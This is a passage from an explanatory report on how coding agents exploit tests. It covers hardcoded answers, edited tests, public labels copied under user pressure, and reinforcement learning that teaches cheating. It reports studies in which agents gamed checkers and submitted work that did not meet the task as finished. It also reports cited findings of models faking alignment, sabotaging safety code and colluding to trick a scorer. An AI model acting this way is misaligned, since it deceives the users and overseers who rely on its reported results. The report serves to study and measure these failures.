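The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human repairs and would have accepted only 68% of them, although the projects had accepted them all at the time. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% became a score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were still 24 points lower on average than their scores on the automatic tests. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the patches that passed those tests.

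Some of the rejected patches passed the tests but didn't solve the problem or broke something else, while others were rejected only for poor style. The models also couldn't respond to comments, as human contributors normally can, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current agents might do better.

Maintainers of everyday projects check code less carefully before accepting it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,105 attempts by coding agents to make software faster, and found that maintainers usually decided quickly and without giving a reason. Often the person who had run the agent also approved its work. Of 306 such cases, 209 were approved within an hour, and 97% of those quick approvals included no text written by a human.

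A rejection can be just as poor a guide to quality. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites research in which many proposals from agents failed because reviewers abandoned them or because they duplicated other work. METR's blind reviews are therefore better evidence of quality than ordinary acceptance rates, even though few maintainers took part.

### Making a test suite stronger

The easiest way to improve a test suite is often to add tests that combine features the existing tests check separately. Testing every combination is rarely possible, since 20 on/off settings have over a million combinations. But there are only 190 pairs of settings, and a single test can cover many pairs at once. In the shop example, testing one member's order just above $50 would expose the mistake.

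Zhao and colleagues tried adding combined tests to the visible suite, with mixed results. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 held-out tests, so the drop amounts to about three tests. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it hardly changed. They concluded that better tests help an agent that could already do the work but lacked information about what was missing, and don't help one that can't make the features work together.

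Generated inputs can include cases nobody thought of. Suppose half the shop's customers are members and list prices are spread evenly between $0 and $100. The function is wrong only for members whose goods are listed between $50 and about $55.55, which is 2.8% of orders. A test with ten random orders would miss the mistake 75% of the time, but a test with 100 would miss it only 6% of the time.

Random test inputs work best on common mistakes. In one of Xie and colleagues' comparisons, the first random input caught 65% as many wrong programs as the whole random set, and later inputs added very little. When an agent designed inputs to cover different kinds of mistake, they caught fewer at first but kept finding new ones. On the Codeforces problems, 50 of these inputs per problem caught 95% of the known wrong programs, versus 81% for the best other method. The known wrong programs were those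 that at least one method had caught, so these percentages rank the methods but don't show how many mistakes all of them missed.

Generated inputs also need to be valid. Xie and colleagues discarded 1,094 apparent discoveries because, in each case, every input that made the program fail broke the problem's rules.

To find out whether a suite is strong enough, a developer can plant faults deliberately. The developer takes a correct program, makes one small change that introduces a mistake, and runs the suite. If every test still passes, the suite can't detect that mistake. For the shop, three planted faults might be:

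- **A discount of 5% instead of 10%.** The test with a member's $40 order fails, so the suite catches this fault.
- **Free delivery only above $50, not at exactly $50.** All three tests pass. The suite needs an order for exactly $50.
- **Free delivery decided before the discount.** All three tests pass again. The suite needs the member's $52 order.

A suite that catches every planted fault may still miss a kind of mistake that nobody chose to plant. Suites can also be tested on real mistakes. Xie and colleagues ran their agents' suites on 26,682 programs that AtCoder had rejected. The suites caught 92 to 93% of them, close to the 94% that the official tests caught when rerun in the same way.

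Planting the right fault in a correct program can reveal that a test suite is missing a whole category of tests. The developer of Claude's compiler could have taken a correct C compiler, removed the check that rejects a `break` statement outside a loop, and run the suite of 900 valid programs. All of them would still have compiled, showing that the suite didn't test whether a compiler rejects invalid programs.

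## Agents that aim at the score

In SpecBench, most programs that failed hidden tests were real attempts at the task, but one C compiler was just a table of stored outputs. *Exploiting the checker*, which AI researchers usually call reward hacking, means meeting the pass condition through a shortcut that doesn't do the intended task. Agents do this in every run of some experiments and almost never in others. The rate depends on the model, the instructions and how easily the agent can reach the answers.

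### What counts as an exploit

Suppose an agent is writing the online shop's payment function and a visible test fails. A member orders goods listed at $40, so the total should be $41, but the function returns $45. The agent reads the message, finds that it left out the members' discount and adds it. This is a legitimate use of feedback, because the discount applies to every member's order.

The agent could instead respond to the same message by exploiting the test, adding a line that returns $41 whenever a member orders goods listed at $40. The test would pass, but members would still pay full price on orders of any other amount.

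Code with an honest mistake can pass too, as when the shop's function checked the $50 minimum for free delivery against the list price. An agent that doesn't know whether the minimum applies before or after the discount might also guess correctly. Its program would be correct, but passing the test would be weak evidence of what the agent would do next time.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) describe a program that solved small cases properly and returned 0 for all large ones, because 0 was usually right. They call such programs "heuristic" and count them separately, because it is hard to tell whether they are a best effort or a way to collect passes.

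### Tests that contradict the task

Some of the clearest evidence comes from tasks whose tests no correct program can pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests in existing programming benchmarks so that they contradict the written task. For example, a task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while one test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. The main instructions told agents to put the written task first, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the two disagreed. An agent that passes has therefore either violated the written task or changed the tests.

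One version of each task changed a single expected answer. Another added a test that required a different answer for an input already tested. On 349 repairs to real software, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with a changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On 103 short contest problems, it passed only 2.9% of the tasks with a changed answer. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models also used other methods, such as writing code that recognised a test's input.

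Instructions made a large difference on the short problems but a much smaller one on the repairs. The table shows how often GPT-5 exploited tests that contradicted each other.

| Change | Type of task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Short contest problems | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Repairs to real software | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and call a human | Repairs to real software | 54% | 9% |

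The loosest instructions for the short problems told the agent to follow the specification and to "pass all tests", but it could not do both. The option to stop worked well for OpenAI's models but much less well for Claude Opus 4.1.

When agents could resubmit after seeing which tests had failed, the average exploitation rate rose from 33% to 38%, and the pass rate on the ordinary versions of the tasks rose from 80% to 83%. Hiding the tests almost eliminated exploitation, but agents then solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided that drop and stopped agents from editing them, though other shortcuts still worked.

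Gabor and colleagues object that a user would arguably want a faulty test corrected. This is fair for everyday work, and it makes some of these passes less worrying than a program that gives wrong answers, but the agents had explicit instructions not to edit the tests.

Newer models still exploit such tasks. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, the model exploited 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, and 20.0% when the prompt discouraged doing so. Claude Opus 4.6 exploited 45.0% and 37.5%, respectively. These problems differ from those in *ImpossibleBench*, so the rates don't show how much models have improved since GPT-5.

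### Finding exploits on solvable problems

On ordinary tasks, an agent may have passed honestly, so researchers have to look at its work. Gabor and colleagues gave agents 154 hard contest problems in a folder where the agents could read and edit the visible tests. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and also had language models judge the finished code. People reviewed the suspicious cases.

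On the 145 problems with sound tests, Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, hardcoded answers 2.1% of the time. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, did so 0.7% of the time, and Google's Gemini CLI never did. Claude Code also wrote heuristic programs for 20.7% of the problems.

The other nine problems had tests that rejected some correct answers or broke the problem's rules. Codex hardcoded answers to four of them, Claude Code to three and Gemini to two. One problem had endless valid answers for one input, but the test accepted only the pair (20250126, 1). An agent that had solved this problem could hardly pass without copying that pair, so hardcoding it isn't evidence that the agent lacked the skill.

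Held-out tests were an imperfect detector. Across all the problems, 14 programs passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one. Seven were exploits, three were heuristic, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude Code's heuristic programs passed both sets of tests.

The judges did better. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one program and missed none of the known cases. But the study had only 12 confirmed cases, and nobody read every program that the detectors had passed. Larger software is also harder to judge: in *ImpossibleBench*, judges caught 86 to 89% of exploits on contest problems but only 42 to 65% on repairs to larger software. For some of the exploits they missed, Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the agent had simply misunderstood the task.

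The 2026 version of *EvilGenie* added newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-v4 Pro. It found no significant trend in exploitation over time across developers. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, exploitation fell as the models solved more problems. Gabor and colleagues caution that exploitation may have moved to harder tasks, which a fixed set of problems wouldn't reveal.

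### Why an agent takes the shortcut

A hardcoded answer doesn't show why the agent wrote it. *Why do models task game* (2026) investigated this with DeepSeek v4 Pro on a version of the prime-number task. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes decided to submit a correct program, then added that it wanted to pass and hardcoded the false answer for 7. The researchers chose five of these sentences about wanting to pass and had the model continue many times with and without them. It hardcoded about 5 percentage points more often with the sentence, a difference that could be due to chance. A striking remark in an agent's reasoning is therefore weak evidence of what caused its behaviour.

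A program without hardcoded answers could pass only five of the task's six tests. DeepSeek hardcoded more often when failing one test meant getting no credit than when it would still get five sixths, whether or not the instructions forbade hardcoding. SWE-bench and many other benchmarks also give credit only if every test passes. If the result holds for other models and tasks, partial credit would reduce the incentive to hardcode.

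In another task, DeepSeek had to speed up a dashboard without changing how its charts looked, while the usual automatic check was off. In one run, it reached the target speed by changing the charts and submitted the work as finished. The researchers restarted this run many times from just before the decision. When they added a notice that the check was back on, the exploit disappeared, while a notice that it was still off made little difference. An honest mistake wouldn't depend on whether a checker was running. This was an unusual run, though, so it doesn't show how common this cause is elsewhere.

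Some exploitation is deliberate. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had worked together for days to trick its scorer into accepting cheats (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

### Pressure to raise a public score

People who use coding agents often look only at a score and ask for a higher one. *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with machine learning tasks. In a pilot, an agent had to write a program that predicted people's income group from census data. It had 600 examples for training, and its score came from a public file of 200 examples that included the right answers. Another 200 examples were kept private to measure how well the program worked on new people.

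GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each did five runs of up to ten rounds. After each round, an automated user reported the public score and asked for improvement. All ten runs reached 100% on the public examples, while accuracy on the private ones stayed near 81%. The agents had used the public answers, for example by copying them into the predictions. GPT-5.4 first did this after an average of 1.4 rounds and Opus 4.6 after 3.6.

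The full benchmark, AgentPressureBench, has 34 tasks adapted from machine learning competitions. Chen and colleagues ran 13 agents three times on each task, for 1,326 runs of up to 30 rounds. They found exploitation in 403 runs (30%), including at least one run of every task. The paper's conclusion gives the number as 462, but the rates it reports for the GPT and Claude families fit 403 much better.

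GPT-5.4 judged whether each run contained an exploit. In a check against human reviewers, it agreed with the majority on 197 of 214 rounds, missed 15 exploits and wrongly flagged two rounds, which suggests that it undercounted exploits. Because one flagged round marked a whole run, even rare false alarms could have added up over 30 rounds. But one Llama model had no flagged runs in 102, so false alarms probably didn't inflate the total much.

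Chen and colleagues then varied the user's tone on three tasks with four agents, which gave 12 runs per setting.

| User's tone | Runs with an exploit by round 5 | Average round of first exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging | 25% | 19.67 |
| Firm | 58.3% | 8.17 |
| Insistent | 75% | 4.08 |
| Abusive | 41.7% | 12.17 |

The number of runs with an early exploit rose from three under the encouraging tone to nine under the insistent one. The abusive tone did not fit this pattern, and the exact figures are uncertain because each agent did each task only once per setting. The extra pressure did not improve the agents' work, since performance on the private data was lower under the insistent tone than under the firm one.

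An explicit rule had a stronger effect. Under the insistent tone and the standard instructions, all 12 runs contained an exploit. When the instructions described the public answers as part of a held-out test and asked agents not to train or tune on them, nine of 12 did. In one run with this wording, Claude Opus 4.6 concluded that it shouldn't train on the answers, then copied them straight into its predictions. When the instructions also ruled out using the answers for direct prediction and told agents not to game the score, only one of 12 runs contained an exploit.

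The standard instructions didn't forbid using the answers, so some agents may have taken this as permission. Users can easily remove that doubt by stating a rule against it. But the repairs in *ImpossibleBench* show that a clear rule doesn't always work, and keeping the answers out of the agent's reach, where possible, is more reliable.

An agent with a perfect public score could have done good work or none at all. On a task about Russian text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied the answers and scored 1.00 on the public data and 0.97 on the private data. When the rule stopped it from copying, it scored 0.97 on both. On a task about locating characters in old Japanese documents, Opus 4.6 also scored 1.00 on the public data by copying, but it scored 0.00 on the private data.

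### Memorised answers on top of a working method

Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, studied exploitation in software for a real app that checks people's recitation of the Quran from memory. The program receives an imperfect computer transcript of a recording. It has to identify the verses and split the transcript between them, or reject the recording if it isn't a recitation. The score is the sum of the errors on these three tasks, so 0 is perfect, and a program that rejects everything scores 2.0.

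Claude Code and Codex worked alone for up to an hour or 30 versions, keeping a change only if it improved the score. Each agent did three runs. In the first study, the agents were scored on the same 258 recordings they worked with, and the report on each failure included the correct verse numbers.

Codex averaged 0.007 and Claude 0.078, but Codex's apparent tenfold advantage may come partly from hardcoded answers. Its three programs contained 39, 19 and 41 hardcoded verse numbers, while Claude's contained none. One line in a Codex program matched a single garbled transcript directly to its verse. The researchers found the numbers by counting six-digit codes in the finished programs, so this result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. The instructions didn't forbid hardcoding.

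For the second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues made four changes:

- They kept 107 of the recordings for a final test that the agents never saw.
- They removed the right answers from the failure reports.
- They told both agents about the held-out recordings and warned that memorised answers wouldn't help with them.
- They isolated each run, because one agent had read another run's work.

The hardcoded verse numbers disappeared. The paper's conclusion attributes this to "one paragraph of disclosure", meaning the notice about the held-out recordings, but its analysis attributes it only to the four changes together. Without the right answers in the failure reports, an agent had much less to copy. To measure the effect of the notice, researchers would need to include it in only some runs and keep everything else the same. A notice alone may not be enough, since describing the answers as a held-out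 test prevented only three of 12 exploits in AgentPressureBench.

On the held-out recordings, Codex was better than Claude at identifying and splitting verses, with an average error of 0.085 against 0.121. Codex's full score was worse, at 0.251 against 0.121, because one of its programs accepted a recording that wasn't a recitation. The final test had only two such recordings, so this mistake added 0.5 to that program's score, and it is weak evidence that Codex was generally worse at rejecting such recordings.

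Askarbekuly and colleagues had expected Codex's method not to transfer, because its memorising looked like a sign that it couldn't solve the problem. But in the first study both agents had independently arrived at the same general method. After 13 versions, Codex's error was already between 0.026 and 0.044, compared with 0.062 to 0.088 for Claude. Codex then hardcoded answers to cases that its method still got wrong, which made its score misleading even though the underlying program worked.

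The held-out test covered only the programs from the second study, so nobody knows how well the first study's programs would have transferred. Three runs per agent on one task are also too few to show that Claude generally avoids exploits, and in AgentPressureBench it used them in 27% of its runs. Both agents independently reported that one recording's label looked wrong and declined to fit their programs to it. A human review confirmed the mistake.

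### Why abler models can exploit more and have smaller gaps

In AgentPressureBench, more capable agents exploited the score more often. Chen and colleagues ranked the agents by performance on the private data and found a correlation of 0.77 with the rate of exploitation after five rounds. In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues found that models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and held-out tests. Both results can be true because Chen and colleagues counted runs that contained an exploit, while the gap in SpecBench also includes honest mistakes.

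A model that exploits the tests more often can still have a smaller gap between its visible and held-out pass rates. Suppose a weaker model never exploits the tests, and its programs pass 98% of the visible tests and 60% of the held-out ones, a gap of 38 points. A stronger model exploits the tests in one run out of ten, passing all the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. In its other runs, it passes 98% of the visible tests and 88% of the held-out ones. Its average gap is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10, or 19 points. This is half the weaker model's gap because the stronger model's programs fail fewer held-out tests when it isn't exploiting the visible ones.

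The shortcuts also differ between the two benchmarks. In AgentPressureBench, an agent can copy the answers with a line or two of code and get a perfect score that honest work would rarely reach. In SpecBench, agents pass nearly all the visible tests without any exploit, so they have less to gain from using one. An exploit there can also take much more code, as with the fake compiler, whose table of stored outputs took 2,900 lines.

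Ability may not be the main cause of the correlation, either. The 13 agents came from only four model families, and exploits appeared in 61% of runs by GPT models, 27% by Claude models, and about 4% by DeepSeek and Llama models combined. These differences could come as much from how each company trains its models as from how capable the models are. Anthropic's more capable reasoning models used exploits less in *EvilGenie*, and Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 used them less than the older Sonnet 3.7 in *ImpossibleBench*.

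Frequent exploitation also makes ability hard to measure. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and, as R&D World reports, detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model. METR was estimating the length of the tasks the model could complete with a given chance of success, measured by the time a person would need. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR treated the attempts that involved cheating. METR considered none of these figures reliable. A lower rate in a later model wouldn't necessarily be reassuring, because the model might have learned to avoid detection, as METR (2026) warns.

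## When training against tests builds a general skill

Reinforcement learning from test outcomes provides the strongest evidence that retries can build ability, because models trained this way often do better on problems they have never seen. Researchers disagree about how much of this improvement is new ability. The same training can also teach a model to cheat, including on tests it was not trained on.

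### How a pass changes the model

When a solution passes, training makes every token (a word or part of one) in it slightly more probable, including those in any mistakes. Training favors the useful steps only over many attempts, because those steps occur more often in passes than in failures.

Suppose a model has two ways of doing subtraction. Half the time it writes the numbers in columns and gets 60% right. The other half, it answers immediately and gets 20% right. Its average is 40%, so the written solutions score 20 percentage points above average and the immediate answers 20 points below. Training therefore makes the model write in columns more often. Once it always does, it gets 60% right, on new subtractions as well as old ones. It improves by using its better method every time, without learning any new arithmetic.

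Varied problems also favour methods over memorised answers. Suppose the training program combines the results of 128 different subtractions in one update, and 60 of them require borrowing. All 60 push the update towards better borrowing, while only one pushes it towards storing the answer to 52 − 27. Memorising would also take a separate change for each answer. With only one training problem, the method loses this advantage, because the stored answer passes just as reliably.

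### Training on one problem

By that reasoning, a model trained on a single problem should learn little more than its answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, tried this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One of their problems was to find the wind speed that would produce a certain pressure on a sail, given the pressure at another speed. The last step is to find the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, although the answer key gave 12.8. Before this training, the model could usually do the earlier steps. It answered 12.7 in 58% of samples and 12.8 in 6%.

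The researchers copied the problem 128 times to fill a batch and had the model write eight solutions to each copy, or 1,024 attempts per training step. Within 100 steps, the model matched the answer key nearly every time. Its average score on six sets of other mathematics problems rose by another 3.4 points over the next 1,440 steps. Late in training, its working on the sail problem became a jumble of several languages that still contained the right calculation, but its solutions to other problems stayed readable and accurate.

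The table gives its scores on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and its average on all six sets.

| Treatment of the model | MATH500 | Average of six sets |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| No training, but the prompt includes the sail problem with a solution | 59.0% | 25.5% |
| Training on the sail problem, with a reward for any answer in the required format | 65.4% | 29.2% |
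| Training on the sail problem, with a reward for matching the answer key | 72.8% | 35.0% |
| Training on 1,209 problems, with a reward for matching the answer key | 73.6% | 35.9% |

Training on one problem worked almost as well as training on all 1,209. Wang and colleagues found the sail problem by first training on the full set and looking for problems where the model's success varied most, so choosing it required all 1,209. But when they trained on other problems one at a time, most also raised the MATH500 score by about 30 points or more. Training on a single geometry problem also raised the score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 48.0% to 55.8%, while training on all 1,209 lowered it to 42.2%.

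Much of the improvement had little to do with mathematics. The untrained model put a final answer in the required box on only 60% of MATH500 problems, and many of its responses ended in endless repetition. Rewarding any boxed answer, right or wrong, produced 29 of the 37 points gained on MATH500 and about two thirds of the gain across the six sets.

The remaining gain depended on which answer the checker accepted. With the key set to 12.7 or 12.8, the model reached 73 to 75% on MATH500. With the key set to 4, a wrong answer that the model could learn to give, it reached 57%. With an arbitrary number that it never guessed, it reached 64%. So rewarding a wrong answer was worse than rewarding nothing. Wang and colleagues chose the best point in each training run by its test scores, which inflates all these figures somewhat, but that probably can't explain a gap of more than 15 points.

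Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that gains from such training should at least beat what a user can get by putting examples in the prompt. The gains here do, but sometimes by only a few points. A larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 51.0% on MATH500 on its own, 75.4% with the solved sail problem in its prompt, and 79.2% after training on that problem.

The method also helped other models much less. Training on the sail problem raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's MATH500 score from 40.8% to 45.8%, but raised its average across the six sets by only 1.5 points. A version of the small Qwen model that had already been trained further went from 73.4% to 74.6%. Training on one problem seems to help most when a model has abilities it doesn't yet use reliably.

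Later work found wider transfer. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training a model on one well-chosen mathematics problem improved its results in physics, chemistry and biology. A problem designed to combine several subjects worked better than any natural one, and training on single problems worked better than training on larger sets.

### Drawing out ability or creating it

Wang and colleagues conclude that the reasoning ability was already in the untrained model. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many tries at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on a single try, but with tens or hundreds of tries, the untrained models caught up and then solved more problems. On one set of problems, a large untrained model was about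 9 points ahead after 128 tries. The researchers found the same pattern in programming and in mathematics with pictures.

Suppose an untrained model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 70% and lowers the second to zero. The average success rate on a single try rises from 16% to 35%. But with 256 tries, the untrained model is almost certain to solve both problems, while the trained one can solve only the first. In one training run by Yue and colleagues, the single-try success rate rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 tries fell.

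With so many tries, a model can also hit the right answer by luck. To check for this, the researchers read the untrained model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K grade-school problems it had solved. For 24 of 25, at least one solution was sound. In programming, a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. So luck doesn't explain the pattern, although the researchers could check only a few problems by hand.

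Unlike reinforcement learning, training on solutions written by a stronger model raised the success rate at every number of tries. The stronger model could supply methods the weaker one lacked, whereas reinforcement learning can only reinforce solutions the weaker model produces itself.

For most users, it hardly matters whether training leads a model to discover new methods or draws out a hidden ability. Someone who asks a question once is better off with a model that gets it right 70% of the time than one that does so 30% of the time, even if both could eventually find the answer. If the target skill is solving new problems on the first try, drawing out a hidden ability improves that skill. The distinction matters more to a developer who hopes that training against tests will lead a model to discover new methods.

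Yue and colleagues studied fairly small models and left open whether much longer training would overcome the limit. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can take a model beyond its original abilities. This is plausible, because practice on easier problems might help the model solve one it had always failed. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) takes a middle position, attributing the effect of training to a few decisions that the untrained model would not make.

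### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on whether the checker matters at all. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH500 score by 21.4 points, while rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1. Since random rewards did nearly three quarters as well, most of the gain can't come from learning which solutions are right.

The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes this to clipping, a rule that limits how far one round of training can change each token's probability. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 2% reaches it at 2.4%, but a token at 90% never does, because its limit would be 108%. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, but clipping limits increases more often for rare tokens, so the model's common behaviors become more common.

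This model often works through mathematics problems by writing code, which tends to give it better answers. Random and other faulty rewards raised the share of its solutions that used code from about 65% to over 90%, according to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a commentary by one of the researchers. As in the subtraction example, the model came to use its better method more often, but here the reward hadn't selected that method. If a model's most common method is a bad one, such rewards should make it worse. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, notes that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or declined.

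*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another explanation, that the Qwen model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, it reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. If so, training with any reward might make it recall the answers more reliably. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model could not have memorised. Only rewarding correct answers produced steady gains. Random rewards did little, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

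*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorised answers inside the network and identifies layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This definition assumes part of the conclusion, since training may have helped the model solve some of those questions.

Others doubt that contamination fully explains the gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's outputs are, and that the training problems it used were probably not in the Qwen model's data. The test problems could still have been in that data, however. *Checking the Checkers* also describes research that attributes the gains to the strength of the model, because the clipping effect seems too small to explain them and some models outside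 the Qwen family improve too. The review leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules.

These doubts also apply to the one-problem experiment, which used the same model family and the same 500 problems. A better test is AIME 2025, a 30-question competition held after the release of Qwen2.5-Math. Training on the sail problem raised the 7B model's score there from 6.7% to 10.8%, or about one more question, and training on all 1,209 problems raised it to 14.6%. Smaller gains are expected on a harder exam, but they are much weaker evidence of general learning than the 28-point gain on MATH500. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the gains from random rewards mostly disappeared on AIME 2025.

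### Practising the form of a test

Two equally able models can get different scores even if neither has seen the questions, because one was trained more on that kind of question. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) calls this *training on the test task*. A developer might include many multiple-choice questions in the training data because popular benchmarks use them. This isn't cheating, but it makes comparisons between models misleading. The paper proposes giving all the models the same training on the task before comparing them.

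Whether such practice counts as skill depends on what the model learned from it. Wang and colleagues checked whether their untrained model was solving problems correctly but putting the answers in the wrong place. They had another model look for correct answers anywhere in the responses. It found them in 35.8% of cases, almost the same as the official score of 36.0%. So when the untrained model failed, it usually hadn't reached a correct answer.

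Learning to finish a solution is part of learning to solve problems, since it is useful to anyone who needs an answer, while learning to draw a box around the answer helps only with graders that look for one. Researchers can separate the two effects by asking for answers in a different form, such as a plain sentence, and measuring how much of the gain remains. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) addresses this question for models' gains on subjects outside their training.

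### Looking for shortcuts in contest programs

Another worry in programming is that reinforcement learning raises scores by teaching models to exploit the tests. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for this directly in *X-Coder*. They trained models for programming contests on generated problems, solutions and tests. The models first learned to imitate stronger models' solutions, then practised on 40,000 problems with reinforcement learning.

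Most of the improvement came from imitation, which raised a 7B model from 17.5% to 60.3% on a set of contest problems. Reinforcement learning then added 2.6 points for that model and 3.3 points for a 14B model. The 2.6-point gain is about as large as the variation between repeated evaluations, but Wu and colleagues found further gains with other models.

They then read 700 programs that a model had written after reinforcement learning, four for each of 175 problems. Sixty contained a shortcut. In 56 of these, the model had hard-coded the answers to the sample cases from the problem description, and the other four returned a constant or a similar guess. Fifty-nine of the 60 failed every hidden test. The other passed, but it didn't need the shortcut because it also contained a correct general method. Shortcuts therefore explain almost none of the model's score.

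Wu and colleagues count 566 passes among the 700 programs, or 81%, which is puzzling because the highest score they report on this set of problems is 63.4%. They also don't name the model they checked. The finding that 59 of the 60 programs failed doesn't depend on the total.

The check also doesn't show that training discouraged shortcuts. The training reward was proportional to the share of tests passed, so a program that handled only a few memorised cases could earn partial credit. Wu and colleagues saw occasional attempts to do this late in training. The hidden tests kept these programs from raising the benchmark score, but training may still have rewarded some of them.

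### When training teaches the shortcut

Khalifa and colleagues built Countdown-Code to study the opposite outcome. Each problem asks the model to reach a target number by arithmetic on given numbers, such as making 23 from 3, 5 and 8. The model writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test. The model can edit both files, so it can pass by solving the problem (3 × 5 + 8), by changing the target to a number it can reach, or by rewriting the test to accept anything. The researchers also check the arithmetic separately, so they know which passes are false.

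Eight models were first trained directly with reinforcement learning that rewarded any pass. Two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the arithmetic, even though cheating would have earned the same reward.

The results changed when the models learned from examples before reinforcement learning. The researchers collected solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were cheats, though o4-mini had not been told to cheat. After training on these solutions, the models still almost never cheated. But most of them started within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually cheated on 96% of problems. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at all.

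A rare cheat can spread this fast because it always passes. If a pass scores 1 and a model solves 60% of problems honestly, each cheat scores 0.4 above the average. A cheat that rewrites the test also works on every problem, so training on varied problems reinforces it just as it would a good general method. Some models gave up correct methods they already had and cheated instead.

The cheating carried over to other programming tasks. On HumanEval, the researchers showed the models up to three tests per problem and had another model identify programs that copied answers from them. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's programs that passed the visible tests, the share that copied answers rose from 3% before any training to 38% after both stages. For the version specialised in programming, it rose from 4% to 41%. On harder problems from the website LeetCode, the final rates were 14% for the general model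 and 10% for the programming version.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had rewritten the test in the arithmetic game, but on HumanEval it adapted its programs to the visible cases. One program was supposed to find a number's largest divisor smaller than the number itself. It always returned 1, which is correct for the two visible cases, 3 and 7. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general tendency to exploit tests. However, the HumanEval tasks had the same two-file layout as the game, and the instructions promised a reward only for passing, so cheating rates might be lower on ordinary requests. The model used to identify cheating also disagreed with human reviewers in some cases.

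According to Khalifa and colleagues, Anthropic's 2025 study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* found that Claude models that had learned to cheat on programming tests also behaved badly in unrelated settings. The models pretended to accept their developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged code for safety research. Khalifa and colleagues didn't test for such behaviour themselves, and they leave open whether a small share of cheats in the training examples could also lead to it.

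### What favours the general method

Wu and colleagues compared two collections of 200,000 solutions for the imitation stage. The 7B model scored 60.3% when trained on one solution to each of 200,000 problems, and 52.5% when trained on eight solutions to each of 25,000 problems. This fits the idea that varied problems favour methods that work widely, though reinforcement learning may respond differently. Variety does not protect against a shortcut that works on every problem.

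Random mistakes in the answer key do little harm. When Wang and colleagues gave 60% of their 1,209 problems wrong answers, the average score after training fell only from 35.9% to 34.6%. With 90% wrong answers, it fell to 31.2%. These losses look small partly because rewarding the format alone would have produced 28.7%. Random mistakes also don't favour any particular wrong method, whereas a model that can always rewrite the test earns a reward for the same cheat every time. A consistent weakness in the checker is therefore a bigger concern than scattered errors.

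Khalifa and colleagues reduced the reward for cheating. If a cheat earns 0.25 instead of 1, honest work earns more on average on any problem that the model solves more than a quarter of the time. These penalties kept cheating below 20% while the models continued to improve at the arithmetic, and larger penalties worked better. In this game, a program can detect cheating by checking whether the model has changed the test or the problem, but subtler shortcuts are harder to penalise. Strict instructions against cheating stopped it but also reduced the share of problems solved to zero.

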